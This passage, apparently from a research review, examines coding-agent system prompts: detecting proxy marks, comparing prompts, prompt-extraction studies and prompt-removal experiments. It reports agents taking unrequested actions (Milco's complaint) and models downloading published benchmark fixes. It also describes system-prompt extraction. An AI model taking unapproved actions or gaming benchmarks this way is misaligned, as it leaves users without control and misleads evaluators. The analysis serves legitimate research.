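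Anthropic has documented other effects of a custom address that are more likely to matter. For example, Claude Code can summarise a very long conversation that the user has left idle. It did not do this behind gateways until 30 October, and it now does so there only when the one-hour prompt cache is on. After a long break, the model could therefore receive a summary over a direct connection but the full history through a gateway.

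A change on 6 November affects auto mode, in which a classifier judges risky actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. When Claude Code runs behind a gateway and Anthropic's server can't check an action, auto mode now asks the user or blocks the action by default, instead of falling back on the program's built-in classifier. A local proxy uses the same address setting as a gateway, so these differences may apply to it too.

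Sending both versions of a prompt through the same proxy also keeps any marks identical, as long as the proxy's address and the computer's time zone stay the same.

### Checking the exact characters

The four apostrophes look almost the same on screen, so the check has to use their numeric codes. This script reads the `sent.jsonl` log from the experiment on code comments:

```python
import json, re

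for row in open("sent.jsonl"):
    body = json.loads(row)["body"]
    text = json.dumps(body, ensure_ascii=False)
    for mark, date in re.findall(r"Today(.)s date is ([\d/-]+)", text):
        print(f"U+{ord(mark):04X}", date)
```

For an unmarked request on 30 June, the script would print `U+0027 2026-06-30`. Any other character code, or a date with slashes, suggests a mark. The script searches the whole request because Thereallo says the date line is in the system prompt, while Schmalbach says only that it is in the model's context.

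It is safer to run the script on the original log, because many word processors automatically replace a plain apostrophe with U+2019, the same character that marked a domain match. Request size is also an unreliable test, because the special apostrophes add one or two bytes but a slash takes up the same space as a hyphen.

This script can find only the marks that Thereallo described. A broader check compares two recordings made in different ways:

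1. Record a short session through the reverse proxy.
2. Close Claude Code, clear `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, and start a new session with the same version, model, project files and first message. Record it with the built-in telemetry.
3. Compare the two request bodies character by character, and look for an explanation for every difference.

Clearing the proxy address is essential because Claude Code writes the date line before telemetry saves the request. If it is still set, both copies will contain the same mark. Differences in session identifiers and in the attribution block's fingerprint are normal, but an unexplained difference in the instructions needs a closer look.

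A forward proxy can also make the second recording, because the code that Thereallo published would not have marked requests sent through one. Zechner's claude-trace can make it too, for the same reason, but it may not work with newer versions. Schmalbach found that by version 2.1.196 the main package had become a small wrapper, with the JavaScript embedded in a separate program for each operating system.

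The user can also test whether the check would detect a mark. With version 2.1.196 installed, the user could edit the hosts file so that the invented name `deepseek.test` points to the local proxy, then use that name in the API address. According to Thereallo's code, the apostrophe should become U+02BC. If a later version produces U+0027 under the same conditions, Anthropic has probably removed that part of the function. The proxy should save these requests and return an error without forwarding them, so that Anthropic doesn't receive the marks under the user's account.

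## What reading and comparing the prompts can show

Anyone with a few recorded or published system prompts can read them side by side. This takes little effort and shows what each developer wanted the model to do. Several authors have also used the prompts to explain how agents behave, which is harder to justify.

### Six prompts side by side

In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (February 2026), Drew Breunig and a co-author at the software company nilenso compared six agents: Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenHands and Kimi CLI. They collected prompts that people had extracted from the agents, cleaned up the text, and used a program to split each prompt by subject so they could see how much of it each subject took up.

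The six agents do much the same job, but their prompts differ a lot. Over a third of the tokens in Cursor's prompt for GPT-5 deal with personality and steering. Kimi CLI's prompt is by far the shortest and has no guidance on workflow. Breunig and his co-author think the prompts differ because each model has its own quirks and developers want a different user experience for each product.

Some instructions recur across the prompts. The prompts for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cursor all instruct the model to limit code comments, and Gemini CLI's adds that the model must never use them to talk to the user. Several prompts also encourage parallel tool calls, in which the model requests several actions at once, such as reading three files, instead of one at a time. Cursor's prompt includes the instruction "DEFAULT TO PARALLEL."

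Breunig and his co-author call such instructions "fighting the weights". On this view, developers repeat a warning because the model learned the opposite habit in training. Public code contains many conversational comments, so a model trained on it writes them too. The examples used to train agents probably show one action at a time, so the model takes one action at a time unless instructed otherwise.

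### Warnings as evidence of trained habits

Willison (2025) made a similar point about Anthropic's chat prompts, comparing them to warning signs that hint at some past act of stupidity. The idea is reasonable, and the developers of one agent recorded their reasons for adding rules. Barbaste and colleagues found that Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, sends rules enforcing tool use to GPT, Gemini, Grok and several other model families, but never to Claude. In code comments, its developers cite failures they saw in particular models.

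Most prompts come without such notes, so readers have to guess. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* labels its explanations as unproven conjecture. For example, Codex's prompt gives the editing tool's name as `apply_patch` and forbids `applypatch` and `apply-patch`. The author suspects that OpenAI trained the model with software that used those older names. That could be right, but OpenAI could also have added the line after a few bug reports about mistyped names.

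Agreement between prompts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because developers copy each other. Barbaste and colleagues found that six agents, which they describe as independently developed, have rules against doing more than the user asked. But they also report that one of the six, OpenCode, has Claude Code's emoji rule word for word and inherits some of Claude Code's early phrasing. OpenCode's default prompt includes rules that answers must be fewer than four lines and that one-word answers are best. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* shows both rules in Claude Code 1.x. A warning that appears in both agents may therefore come from one team's experience with one model.

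Other instructions may reflect a developer's preference more than any habit of the model. nilenso notes that OpenAI's Codex prompt includes an instruction not to add tests to a codebase that has none, while Google's Gemini CLI prompt includes one to add tests with every new feature or bug fix.

Version histories can also show whether a rule disappears when a new model arrives. To build his history, Zechner downloaded old Claude Code releases, removed a check that made outdated versions quit, and recorded one request from each. The software company Piebald keeps another history, *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), which lists changes across 216 versions, starting with 2.0.14.

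*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the prompts before and after the September 2025 release, which came with Sonnet 4.5. Version 2.0 softened the four-line limit to a general guideline and dropped a ban on unrequested comments. The author thinks Anthropic had trained the new model to behave that way without being told. nilenso draws a similar conclusion about Codex from OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.2-codex, which is half the length of the GPT-5.2 prompt and lacks its section on autonomy.

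But developers also remove rules for other reasons. In Claude Code 2.0, Anthropic removed the ban on unrequested commits (saved changes to a project's history) from the section on doing tasks and put one in a new section on Git safety. A reader who looked only at the first section would think Anthropic had dropped the rule. Mistral, however, changed its policy. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe's prompt used to forbid such commits and now gives the model instructions for making them.

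By July 2026, the Claude Code team had cut the system prompt by 80% for its most capable models, while older models kept the full text. Two team members explained why in Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). Thariq Shihipar said that examples had made the newer models less creative and that prohibitions could confuse Claude when they conflicted with a user's instructions. Cat Wu said that some rules, such as verifying every change to a user interface, were right only about 90% of the time. The cut depended on better models, whose judgement the team trusts more, but this doesn't mean that Anthropic had trained them to follow each deleted rule.

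### Instructions on when to ask the user

nilenso's *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* uses the prompts to explain why users find Codex more independent. The prompt for GPT-5.2 tells the model to persist until it has handled the whole task. Unless the user clearly wants a plan or an answer, it should change the code instead of describing a solution. Claude Code's prompt encourages the model to ask questions when instructions are ambiguous or it is unsure of a decision. An earlier version told it to answer a question about how to do something before starting to do it.

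The author concludes that Codex is built to complete tasks and Claude Code to keep the user's consent. The quotations support a difference in emphasis, but each prompt also contains the opposite advice. The Codex prompt tells the model to work with "surgical precision" in an existing codebase, and the Claude Code prompt allows it to take follow-up actions.

The author also admits that it is hard to separate the effect of the prompt from that of training. For example, the release notes describe GPT-5.2-codex as a model for long-running tasks, even though its prompt has no section on persistence. Someone who read only the prompts might expect it to give up sooner than GPT-5.2.

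The software around the model also affects how often an agent stops. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in the user's place, so the agent can interrupt people less often even if the instructions about asking questions stay the same.

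### Contradictions within a prompt

In *Arbiter* (2026), Tony Mason, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and Georgia Tech, used two methods to look for conflicts inside individual prompts. He examined the February 2026 prompts of Claude Code 2.1.50, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

The first method applied fixed rules to Claude Code's prompt only. Mason divided the text into 56 blocks and labelled each one by subject and by whether it required, forbade, advised or explained something. Mason then used five rules to check pairs of blocks for contradictions, overlapping instructions, unclear priorities, unstated dependencies and exact duplicates. Comparing every pair under every rule would have taken about 15,680 checks, but skipping unrelated pairs reduced this to between 100 and 200.

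Mason reported 21 patterns of interference, which he labelled by hand. Thirteen were overlaps, where the prompt repeated a rule in slightly different words, and four were direct contradictions. Nobody else labelled the text independently, so the number of conflicts he missed is unknown.

The contradictions involve TodoWrite, Claude Code's tool for keeping a to-do list. One part of the prompt requires the model to always use it, while the instructions for committing code forbid it. If a user asks the agent to fix a bug and commit the result, only the first rule applies during the fix, but both apply at the commit. Mason argues that the model then has to break one.

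However, many people would read the narrower rule as an exception to the general one. If the model does the same, it will use the list during the fix but not during the commit, and the contradiction will do no harm. Mason acknowledges that he studied only the text, so his results don't show how often the contradiction causes a mistake.

For the second method, he gave each prompt to a series of language models and asked them to note anything interesting. He also gave each model the earlier findings and told it not to repeat them. Ten models produced 116 findings on Claude Code, two produced 15 on Codex, and three produced 21 on Gemini CLI. The 152 findings cost 27 cents in total.

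These totals do not show that Claude Code's prompt is the worst of the three. Mason stopped the Codex and Gemini readings as soon as one model reported that another pass was unnecessary, but continued with Claude Code until three in a row had reported this. The sixth model run on Claude Code's prompt added only five findings and the seventh added 20, so the shorter Codex and Gemini series may have missed many problems.

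The findings are also unconfirmed. In a corrected version from October 2026, Mason withdrew his claim that people and other models had checked them. He had recorded no human verdict on any individual finding, and the models could not confirm each other's findings because he had told them not to repeat any. Some of the 152 may be false, and no one has estimated how many.

One finding shows how a reader could follow up such a lead. Gemini CLI had a tool called `save_memory` for storing a user's preferences, but the format for summarising a long conversation had no place for them. One of the models concluded that the agent would lose the preferences when it summarised the conversation. Google fixed a bug in the same component, which Mason counts as independent confirmation, but that bug was an infinite loop, not a loss of preferences.

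A better test would be to save a preference with the `save_memory` tool, fill the context until the agent compacts it into a summary, and see whether the preference survives. The result could depend on where the tool stores the preference. Barbaste and colleagues report that text in a GEMINI.md file goes into the system prompt, so a preference kept there should survive even if the summary omits it. This test would need an older version of Gemini CLI, because by July 2026 its prompt included a statement that no `save_memory` tool existed.

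### Why two studies disagree about length

Breunig and his co-author report that Claude Code's prompt is less than half as long as Codex's. Mason reports that it is five times as long as Codex's, or about 3.5 times as long in characters. The reports probably differ mainly because they counted different text.

| Text counted | Source | Lines | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.0, system prompt only | *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* | 169 | Not given |
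| Claude Code 2.0, tool definitions only | *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* | 851 | Not given |
| Claude Code 2.1.50, including more than 15 tool definitions | Mason | 1,490 | 78,000 |
| Codex CLI, prompt file | Mason | 298 | 22,000 |
| Gemini CLI, with every optional section | Mason | 245 | 27,000 |

Mason's text for Claude Code includes tool definitions, but his text for Codex is a single prompt file that leaves out the definitions Codex sends separately. This can reverse a comparison of length. The Claude Code 2.0 prompt is shorter than Mason's Codex file when its tool definitions are excluded, but with them it is 1,020 lines, more than three times the length of that file.

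Tool definitions may account for more of the text in Claude Code 2.1.50's prompt than Mason's figure of 35% suggests, although that figure seems to weaken this explanation. The 35% is a share of structural units such as paragraphs and lists, regardless of their length. Mason also lists the instructions for commits and pull requests (proposals to merge a change) separately from the tools, whereas in Zechner's 2025 recordings the pull-request instructions are in the Bash tool's description.

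Breunig and his co-author do not say which versions they measured or whether they counted tools. They quote a ban on comments that was gone from Claude Code by version 2.0, so at least some of their text may be old. Leaving out the tools explains why they found Claude Code's prompt shorter, but it does not reproduce their exact result, because 169 lines is 57% of 298. The result also depends on which Codex prompt is used, since the GPT-5.2 prompt is twice as long as the GPT-5.2-codex prompt.

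Even a careful word count of a system prompt would describe only one configuration. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) notes that Claude Code's prompt has no single published word count. Since the 80% cut, the prompt's length has also depended heavily on the model.

### Where the text came from

A public repository shows the exact wording of prompts, but the agent may not use that wording. Barbaste and colleagues found that in July 2026 Codex's repository still contained prompt files that the program no longer used. Codex now gets its prompts from a list of models that OpenAI can update on its server, and the program includes a copy only as a fallback. Mason had to write a program to assemble Gemini CLI's prompt from its parts. He switched on every optional feature, so the result may not match the prompt in any real user's session.

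Readers who have an agent's source code can check the prompt against the software. The description of OpenCode's editing tool says that it will return an error if the model has not read the file first. Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code, so if the model does read a file before editing it, the software is not forcing it to.

For a closed program like Claude Code, people can search the package that Anthropic distributes for prompts. Piebald listed 515 separate prompts for version 2.1.186 in June 2026. The package contains text for many situations, including some that a particular user never encounters.

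The accidental leak of Claude Code's source in March 2026 made it easier to see when each part of the prompt applied. Barbaste and colleagues found that some instructions were only for Anthropic's internal versions, including numerical limits on reply length and a ban on falsely claiming that tests had passed. Someone who missed those conditions might think every user received the instructions. The leak also covers only one version of the source. Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206 by July, and the researchers had no newer source to read.

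Recorded traffic can help check such claims. Barbaste and colleagues state that none of the eleven prompts contains an instruction to refuse harmful requests. Yet the Claude Code prompt that Hodgson recorded in December 2025 includes an instruction to refuse requests for denial-of-service attacks and other destructive techniques. Anthropic may have removed this instruction before the leak, or the researchers may have overlooked it.

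Mason recorded 49 Claude Code sessions in early March 2026 and found that, within a version, only environment details such as the date and current folder changed. This suggests that one recording can represent many similar sessions, but users with another model or account type may receive different text.

Prompt extraction is less reliable because the model supplies the text. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent to question 41 models about their instructions. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated answers were similar enough in meaning, as measured by a consistency score.

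The researchers did not check these scores against recorded traffic. For some systems, they compared the extracted text with published prompts or with text taken from Claude Code's package. On a scale where 1 is the closest match, the text scored 0.94 for one Claude Code subagent, 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI. In controlled tests with known prompts, higher consistency went with greater accuracy.

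For most of the 41 models, Zheng and colleagues had no original prompt to compare with the extracted one, so the score shows only that the model's answers agreed with each other. A model could give similar answers each time by describing habits from training, even if the request contained no system prompt. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim. Extraction can give the gist of a prompt, but an analysis that depends on exact wording, like Mason's, needs a better source.

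### From a passage to a cause

In *Proceed Without Asking* (July 2026), Elliot Milco described his growing frustration with Claude Code, which kept doing things he had not asked for. When he tried to find out why, the agent showed him a passage from its system prompt that read, "The user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task." The passage also instructed the model to go ahead with reversible actions that followed from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope.

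Milco found the same words in the Claude Code program file, so the agent had not invented them. But on his work account, the agent said its prompt did not contain the passage. He suggested Anthropic might be withholding it from enterprise accounts or testing it on some users. That is possible, but the agent's answer is weak evidence that the passage was missing, and he does not report recording the requests from either account.

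Milco blames the passage for the unrequested actions, and it could well have contributed, since it tells the model not to ask for permission. But it does not explain his other complaint, that the agent read too much into his requests and pursued directions he had never approved. The passage allows only actions that follow from the request, so a model that followed it correctly would have stopped before a real change of scope.

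Training is another possible cause. Wu told Willison that Anthropic teaches Claude to make good assumptions when a request is not specific. A model trained this way might sometimes assume too much, with or without the passage. Milco's wording or a recent change of model could also have contributed.

To fix this, he added a section to his CLAUDE.md file saying that the user was watching and that the agent must refer technical decisions to him. He does not report whether this helped. If it did, that would show a firm instruction to ask questions can work, but it might work just as well if the original problem came from training.

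A better test would remove only the passage, as in the experiment on the rule about comments. Milco would first have to check that the passage appears in his recorded requests. Some of the tasks would need to contain an ambiguity that a careful developer would ask about. If the agent made clearly fewer unrequested changes without the passage, he would have good evidence that the passage was partly responsible.

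## Experiments that swap or remove the system prompt

Reading a system prompt can suggest what it does, but showing its effect requires an experiment that changes only the prompt. Breunig and his co-author tried this alongside their comparison of the six prompts. They ran Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with either Claude Code's system prompt or Codex's on problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks from real software projects.

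The two agents began to work differently almost immediately. With Claude Code's prompt, the model tried a change, looked at what broke and fixed it, while the same model with Codex's prompt studied the code and documentation first, then implemented its solution once. This difference appeared in many of the problems.

Both agents solved every task in the subset that the authors used. Because success was equal, the difference in workflow can't be a side effect of one agent getting stuck, so the swap is decent evidence that the prompt affects how the model works. The authors also claim that the model sets a ceiling on performance and that "the system prompt determines whether this peak is reached". The result is almost useless for testing this, because the model reached the peak on these tasks with either prompt. Harder tasks might have shown a difference in success, but the authors report none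 that did.

They don't give the number of tasks either. If there were ten, an agent whose prompt made it fail a fifth of the time would still have solved all ten about once in nine tries. They also don't explain how they picked the subset. If they kept only tasks that every agent solved, the selection itself would explain the equal scores.

It is also unclear which harness they used. They introduce the experiment by explaining that OpenCode accepts custom system prompts, then describe both agents as "running the Claude Code harness". If the harness was OpenCode, neither agent was the real Claude Code, and both had OpenCode's tool definitions. In either case, Codex's prompt refers to Codex's editing tool, `apply_patch`. They don't say whether they adapted such references, and a model with instructions for a tool it doesn't have might well behave more cautiously.

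### Swapping the whole harness

Several larger studies from 2026 replaced the entire harness, including the prompt. They can't isolate the prompt's effect, but they give a rough idea of how large it could be.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes and similar changes from real projects. Their main contribution was to repeat runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same harness also changed a median of 13%.

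Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks. Claude Code sends the most text with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends the least, but their success rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points on average, with a 90% interval from -0.9 to +1.2. If Claude Code's long prompt raised the success rate by several points, some other part of Claude Code would have to lower it by about the same amount. That could happen with one model, but it is unlikely to happen with all four.

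The average hides some variation. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code was 2 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, and the interval (0.4 to 3.9) excludes zero. Mini-SWE-agent also has a system prompt, so this compares a lot of prompt text with a little. Nobody tested a model without a system prompt.

One larger gap appeared with the model Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. Liu and Han link this to OpenCode not asking the model to continue replies that hit the output length limit. Someone who had only the scores and the three prompts could easily have blamed OpenCode's prompt instead.

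The harness has a clearer effect on token use and on the way agents fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three harnesses. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models on 50 tasks and found that each harness had its own typical failures, whichever model it ran. In OpenCode, for example, agents tended to fall into idle loops and run out of time.

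This fits the result of the swap with Opus 4.5, which changed how the model worked but not how often it succeeded. But tools, time limits and the handling of long conversations could all produce such differences even if the prompt had no effect.

### System prompts in single-reply code generation

The most detailed experiment on system prompts and code didn't use agents. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) asked models to write single functions from a description, then ran tests on the code. They used 230 Java and 230 Python tasks from the CoderEval benchmark.

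The experiment used five system prompts, each containing the one before it plus one more rule. The shortest, at 21 tokens, tells the model that it is a skilled code generator and describes the job. The second adds a rule to follow the function's stated inputs and outputs exactly. The next three add, in turn, rules to handle invalid input, to think step by step in private, and to cover edge cases. The longest prompt is 117 tokens.

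The abstract reports 360 configurations, but it lists four models, five prompts, three ways of providing examples, two languages and two temperatures, which multiply to only 240. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words.) The difference comes from the number of attempts. At temperature 0, each model gave one answer per task. At temperature 1, the researchers scored a single answer in one setting and the best of five in another. Counting these as three settings instead of two temperatures gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 360, which matches the number of success rates in the paper's main tables.

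Cheng and Mastropaolo compared the four longer prompts with the shortest one in each configuration, for a total of 288 comparisons. Whether a longer prompt made a statistically significant difference depended mostly on the language and on whether the request included sample solutions.

| Setting | Comparisons | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java, no examples | 48 | 2 | 5 |
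| Java, three examples | 96 | 59 | 0 |
| Python, no examples | 48 | 0 | 1 |
| Python, three examples | 96 | 1 | 0 |

When the prompt contained no examples, the same added text could help one model and hurt another. At temperature 0, the prompt with the rule about thinking raised the Java success rate from 37% to 43% for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but lowered it from 33% to 27% for the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

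Many of the 59 gains in Java only made up for accuracy lost by adding examples to the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B solved 40% of the Java tasks with the shortest prompt and no examples. Adding the same three examples to every task cut this to 14%. With those examples, the longest prompt raised it to 30%, still below the 40% without examples. Examples chosen for their similarity to the task reduced accuracy less, and in one setting GPT-OSS-20B did slightly better with them and the longest prompt than in any setting without examples.

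The paper's effect sizes also need careful reading. It describes code from the 32B model as 19 times more likely to be correct with one of the longer prompts. The prompt clearly helped, but the success rate rose only by about half, from 31% to 47%. The 19 is a matched odds ratio, which is the number of tasks the model newly solved divided by the number it newly failed. The success rates imply that it newly solved about 38 tasks and newly failed about 2.

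The paper states that no Python setting had a significant gain, but its own results include one, for the smallest model, which went from 22% to 28% with fixed examples and five attempts. One gain and one loss in 144 comparisons is still very little. The researchers suggest that Java's strict type rules give a prompt more to influence, but they didn't test this.

These results may not carry over to coding agents. In one Java task, the 32B model had to write a method that reads data into a buffer, and it passed the tests with only one of the five prompts. Two of its answers differed only in a line that reset a variable called `position`, which the reference solution doesn't use, and the version with that line failed. The model had to guess which variables the surrounding code contained, whereas an agent could have opened the file, run the tests and deleted the line. A prompt that improves the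 first guess may matter less when the model can correct itself. But an agent receives its prompt at every step, so a small effect on each decision could add up over a long session. The study can't show which of these effects is larger.

The version that passed wasn't a good solution either. It assumes all the data arrives in one piece, which happened to be true in the tests.

### Removing a persona and removing knowledge

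In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code control of a body on a small simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring, but didn't give it a task. Thirteen agents with Claude Opus 4.7 each spent thirty hours there. They built towers, laid out patterns and invented games such as bowling.

The agents had a file called `SOUL.md` that described them as curious and easily bored, which may have been why they explored. To test this, the researchers ran five more agents without the file and with a reduced system prompt. They found no clear difference in the range of activities.

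If the persona had been the only reason for the activity, all five agents should have been idle, and a sample of five is enough to detect that. It is too small to detect a moderate change, because even if all five explored, the true share of such agents that explore could be as low as 55%. The measure also counted only activities from a fixed list, so it would have missed differences within an activity.

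The experiment probably left Claude Code's own prompt in place. Cloos and colleagues say they added their text to the default prompt, so the "reduced" version most likely shortened only their addition. They also kept the templates for the agents' memory files, which include instructions to record hypotheses and what would confirm or refute them. Those instructions already encourage some experimentation. The result therefore suggests that Opus 4.7 doesn't need a curious persona to explore, but it provides little evidence about Claude Code's standard instructions and none about whether removing them would affect code.

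In another experiment in the same paper, removing text had a strong effect. The agents kept notes on what they had learned, and the software added those notes to the system prompt at the start of each session. One agent had discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produces new blocks. The researchers deleted every mention of this from its notes and asked the agent to build as many five-block towers as it could in an hour. Over five attempts, it averaged two towers instead of six. Its scores on three other tasks didn't change significantly.

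Some notes were harmful. A different agent had falsely written that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. The agent built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note.

The persona described a disposition the model seems to have anyway, while the note about the rock gave the model a fact it could otherwise learn only by experiment. Two other removal studies from 2026 show the same thing in more practical work. Both removed guidance that researchers had written for a particular field, rather than any part of a coding agent's standard prompt.

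*MatToolBench* (2026) tests agents that use materials-science software. On tasks involving one online database, GPT-5.4 succeeded 15% of the time with workflow hints in its prompt and never without them. The hints included an example call to the database's API, which the model otherwise had to reconstruct from memory. In a graph-drawing program, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9 out of 16 points with full guidance, 8 with less and 3 with none.

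*TSFLab* (2026), which describes a set of tools for forecasting research, reports a removal test with coding agents on four tasks, with three attempts at each. Removing the guide to the field (entry instructions and skills) lowered the completion rate more than removing any other component. Without it, the agents wrote their own code for loading data, and every rejected attempt split one standard dataset at the wrong points. Twelve attempts are too few to measure the effect precisely, but the repeated error makes it fairly clear that the agents failed because the correct split was a convention of the field, which they had no good way to guess.

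Much of a coding agent's standard prompt asks for behavior that a recent model may show without being told, such as concise answers, tidy code and care with other people's work. Other parts contain facts the model would otherwise lack, such as the current folder or an unusual tool format. An experiment that removes the whole prompt at once measures the combined effect of both.

### Technology choices in 2,430 runs

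When a user asks for a new app without specifying the technologies, the agent has to choose the framework, the database and the rest. In *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, Ong argues that the agent's preferences don't come from a hidden system prompt. Ong works at Amplifying, which benchmarks coding agents, and draws on 2,430 Claude Code runs that required such choices.

The runs show strong preferences. Vercel was the choice in all 86 answers about where to host a JavaScript app. All 29 times Opus 4.6 had to choose a JavaScript library for working with databases, it picked Drizzle rather than its older competitor Prisma. Ong attributes this mainly to training data, because developers have recently been writing about Drizzle.

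But he describes no run that varied the system prompt. His case against the prompt as the cause comes from reading it. The extracted prompts for Claude Code and Codex don't name React, Vercel or any other product, and they include an instruction to follow the conventions of the existing project. This does rule out the simplest theory, that Anthropic listed its favourite products in the prompt.

Ong also reports that rewording a request led to the same choice about 76% of the time. This test measures the effect of the user's wording. It can't isolate the effect of the system prompt, which was part of every request. The runs spanned several versions of Claude Code, and its prompt changes between versions, but Ong doesn't compare the choices by prompt. The model may also have changed between those versions.

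A prompt can influence a choice without naming any product. The Claude Code excerpt that Ong quotes includes the rule "NEVER assume that a given library is available, even if it is well known." In 12 of his 20 categories, the agent's most common choice was to write its own solution instead of using an existing product. The rule might have contributed to that, or the model might tend to write its own code even without it. Testing which explanation is right would require runs without the rule.

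The test would need only short sessions, because agents choose a database library early. One group of agents would get Claude Code's prompt, and another would get a neutral text with no programming advice. If both kept choosing Drizzle, the preference would likely come from training. A third group could get an added line naming Prisma. If that group switched, it would show that the prompt can override the preference even if it didn't create it. Ong says that one line in a project's CLAUDE.md can settle such a choice. He cites an engineer who credits a good CLAUDE.md with cutting wrong architecture suggestions by roughly 70%, but doesn't say how the engineer measured this.

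### An agent that ran without its prompt

Developers sometimes remove a system prompt by accident. On 2 May 2026, the open-source project t3code accepted a fix to its code for running Claude as an agent. The contributor, D3OXY (2026), explained in *fix(claude-agent): opt into claude_code system prompt preset* that t3code started Anthropic's Agent SDK without setting a system prompt. Since version 0.1.0, the SDK has added Claude Code's prompt only when a developer asks for it, so t3code's agent had been running without it.

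The agent kept running despite the omission, so no error revealed the missing text. It is hard to tell whether users noticed a difference before the correction, because an accident like this has no control group. Even many complaints could have had other causes.

Sources differ on what the agent had in place of the prompt. D3OXY calls the default empty, as did Anthropic's documentation in November 2025. The current documentation describes a minimal prompt that covers tool calling but leaves out the rest, including the security and safety instructions. The default may have changed, or the later description may be more exact. Either way, a developer who relies on those instructions doesn't get them by default.

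The same default can spoil an experiment. Running `claude -p` from the command line uses Claude Code's prompt, but calling the SDK with no prompt setting doesn't. A researcher who ran half the sessions each way would unknowingly be comparing two prompts. Saving the first request of every session would reveal the mistake.

### How to design a prompt swap

A good prompt swap, like the experiment on code comments, keeps the model, harness, tools and tasks fixed. Popular harnesses can have more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite, so automatic updates should be off. The model setting should name an exact version.

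Removing a prompt also shortens the request, which can change the result by itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of deleting a skill (a set of instructions for one kind of job), which removes guidance but also changes the context length. Length matters most when context space is limited. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited an agent to 20,480 tokens of context and changed how the harness handled a full window, mainly by shortening old tool results. The agent then solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. A prompt of 4,200 tokens, the size in Anthropic's sample session, would fill a fifth of that window, so deleting it could improve the results even if every instruction in it were good.

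A neutral prompt with the same number of tokens, in the same position, deals with this problem. It could describe something unrelated to the work, such as the history of a town. Every version has to include the current folder and any instructions for formatting tool calls, or the agent may fail for trivial reasons. No text is perfectly neutral, so it helps to use two neutral prompts and check that they give similar results.

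With a few versions of the prompt, the experiment can separate several possible causes:

| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Original prompt and an unchanged rerun | How much results vary by chance |
| Original prompt and neutral text of the same length | An effect of the instructions |
| Neutral text and a minimal prompt | An effect of length |
| Original prompt and another agent's prompt | An effect of which instructions the model gets |

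Most studies leave out the rerun. Liu and Han estimate that with 45 tasks, a researcher would detect a 12-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would show up four times in five. A small experiment can still detect a large change in workflow, but it isn't enough to show that two prompts are equally successful.

The tasks should be ones where the model solves some and fails others, so that a new prompt can raise or lower its success rate. The agents also need to work offline, or at least without access to the published solutions. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts, and they discarded those runs. A prompt that encourages research before coding might lead to more of these downloads and appear to make the model better at programming.

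Success, workflow and limits need separate measures. To measure success, experimenters should hide the final tests from the agent and compare its results on the same task under each prompt. Counting the tasks gained and lost is more informative than comparing averages, because an average wouldn't show the change if a new prompt led the agent to solve ten more tasks but fail ten it had solved before.

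To compare workflow, researchers can use each session's log to count how many files the agent read before its first edit, how often it ran the tests and how many questions it asked, for example. If a person or another model has to judge the style of work, the judge shouldn't be told which prompt the agent had. Cloos and colleagues similarly removed model names from the transcripts before an AI judge rated them.

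Limits set by the system prompt need their own tasks, since ordinary bug fixes rarely test them. A test could put the quickest solution in a folder that the system prompt puts off limits. The log should record failed and successful attempts to open that folder separately, since the harness may have blocked some of them. The test set should also include harmless tasks that resemble forbidden ones, to show whether a prompt makes the agent refuse legitimate work.

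The neutral prompt would also show how much each prompt changed Opus 4.5's behavior, which the swap alone could not. Breunig and his co-author attribute each workflow to its prompt, but the model may already tend to try a change and fix what breaks. If it did so with the neutral prompt, Claude Code's prompt would have added little and Codex's prompt would be responsible for most of the difference. If it studied the code first, the reverse would be true.

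## How one line about length lowered Claude Code's coding scores

Swapping a whole system prompt can show that the prompt matters, but finding out which instruction matters requires removing one line at a time. Anthropic did this in April 2026, after weeks of complaints that Claude Code had become worse, and concluded that a line about length had hurt its coding.

The line told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final replies to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, explains that the new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write much more than Opus 4.6. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing, so it released the line with the model on 16 April.

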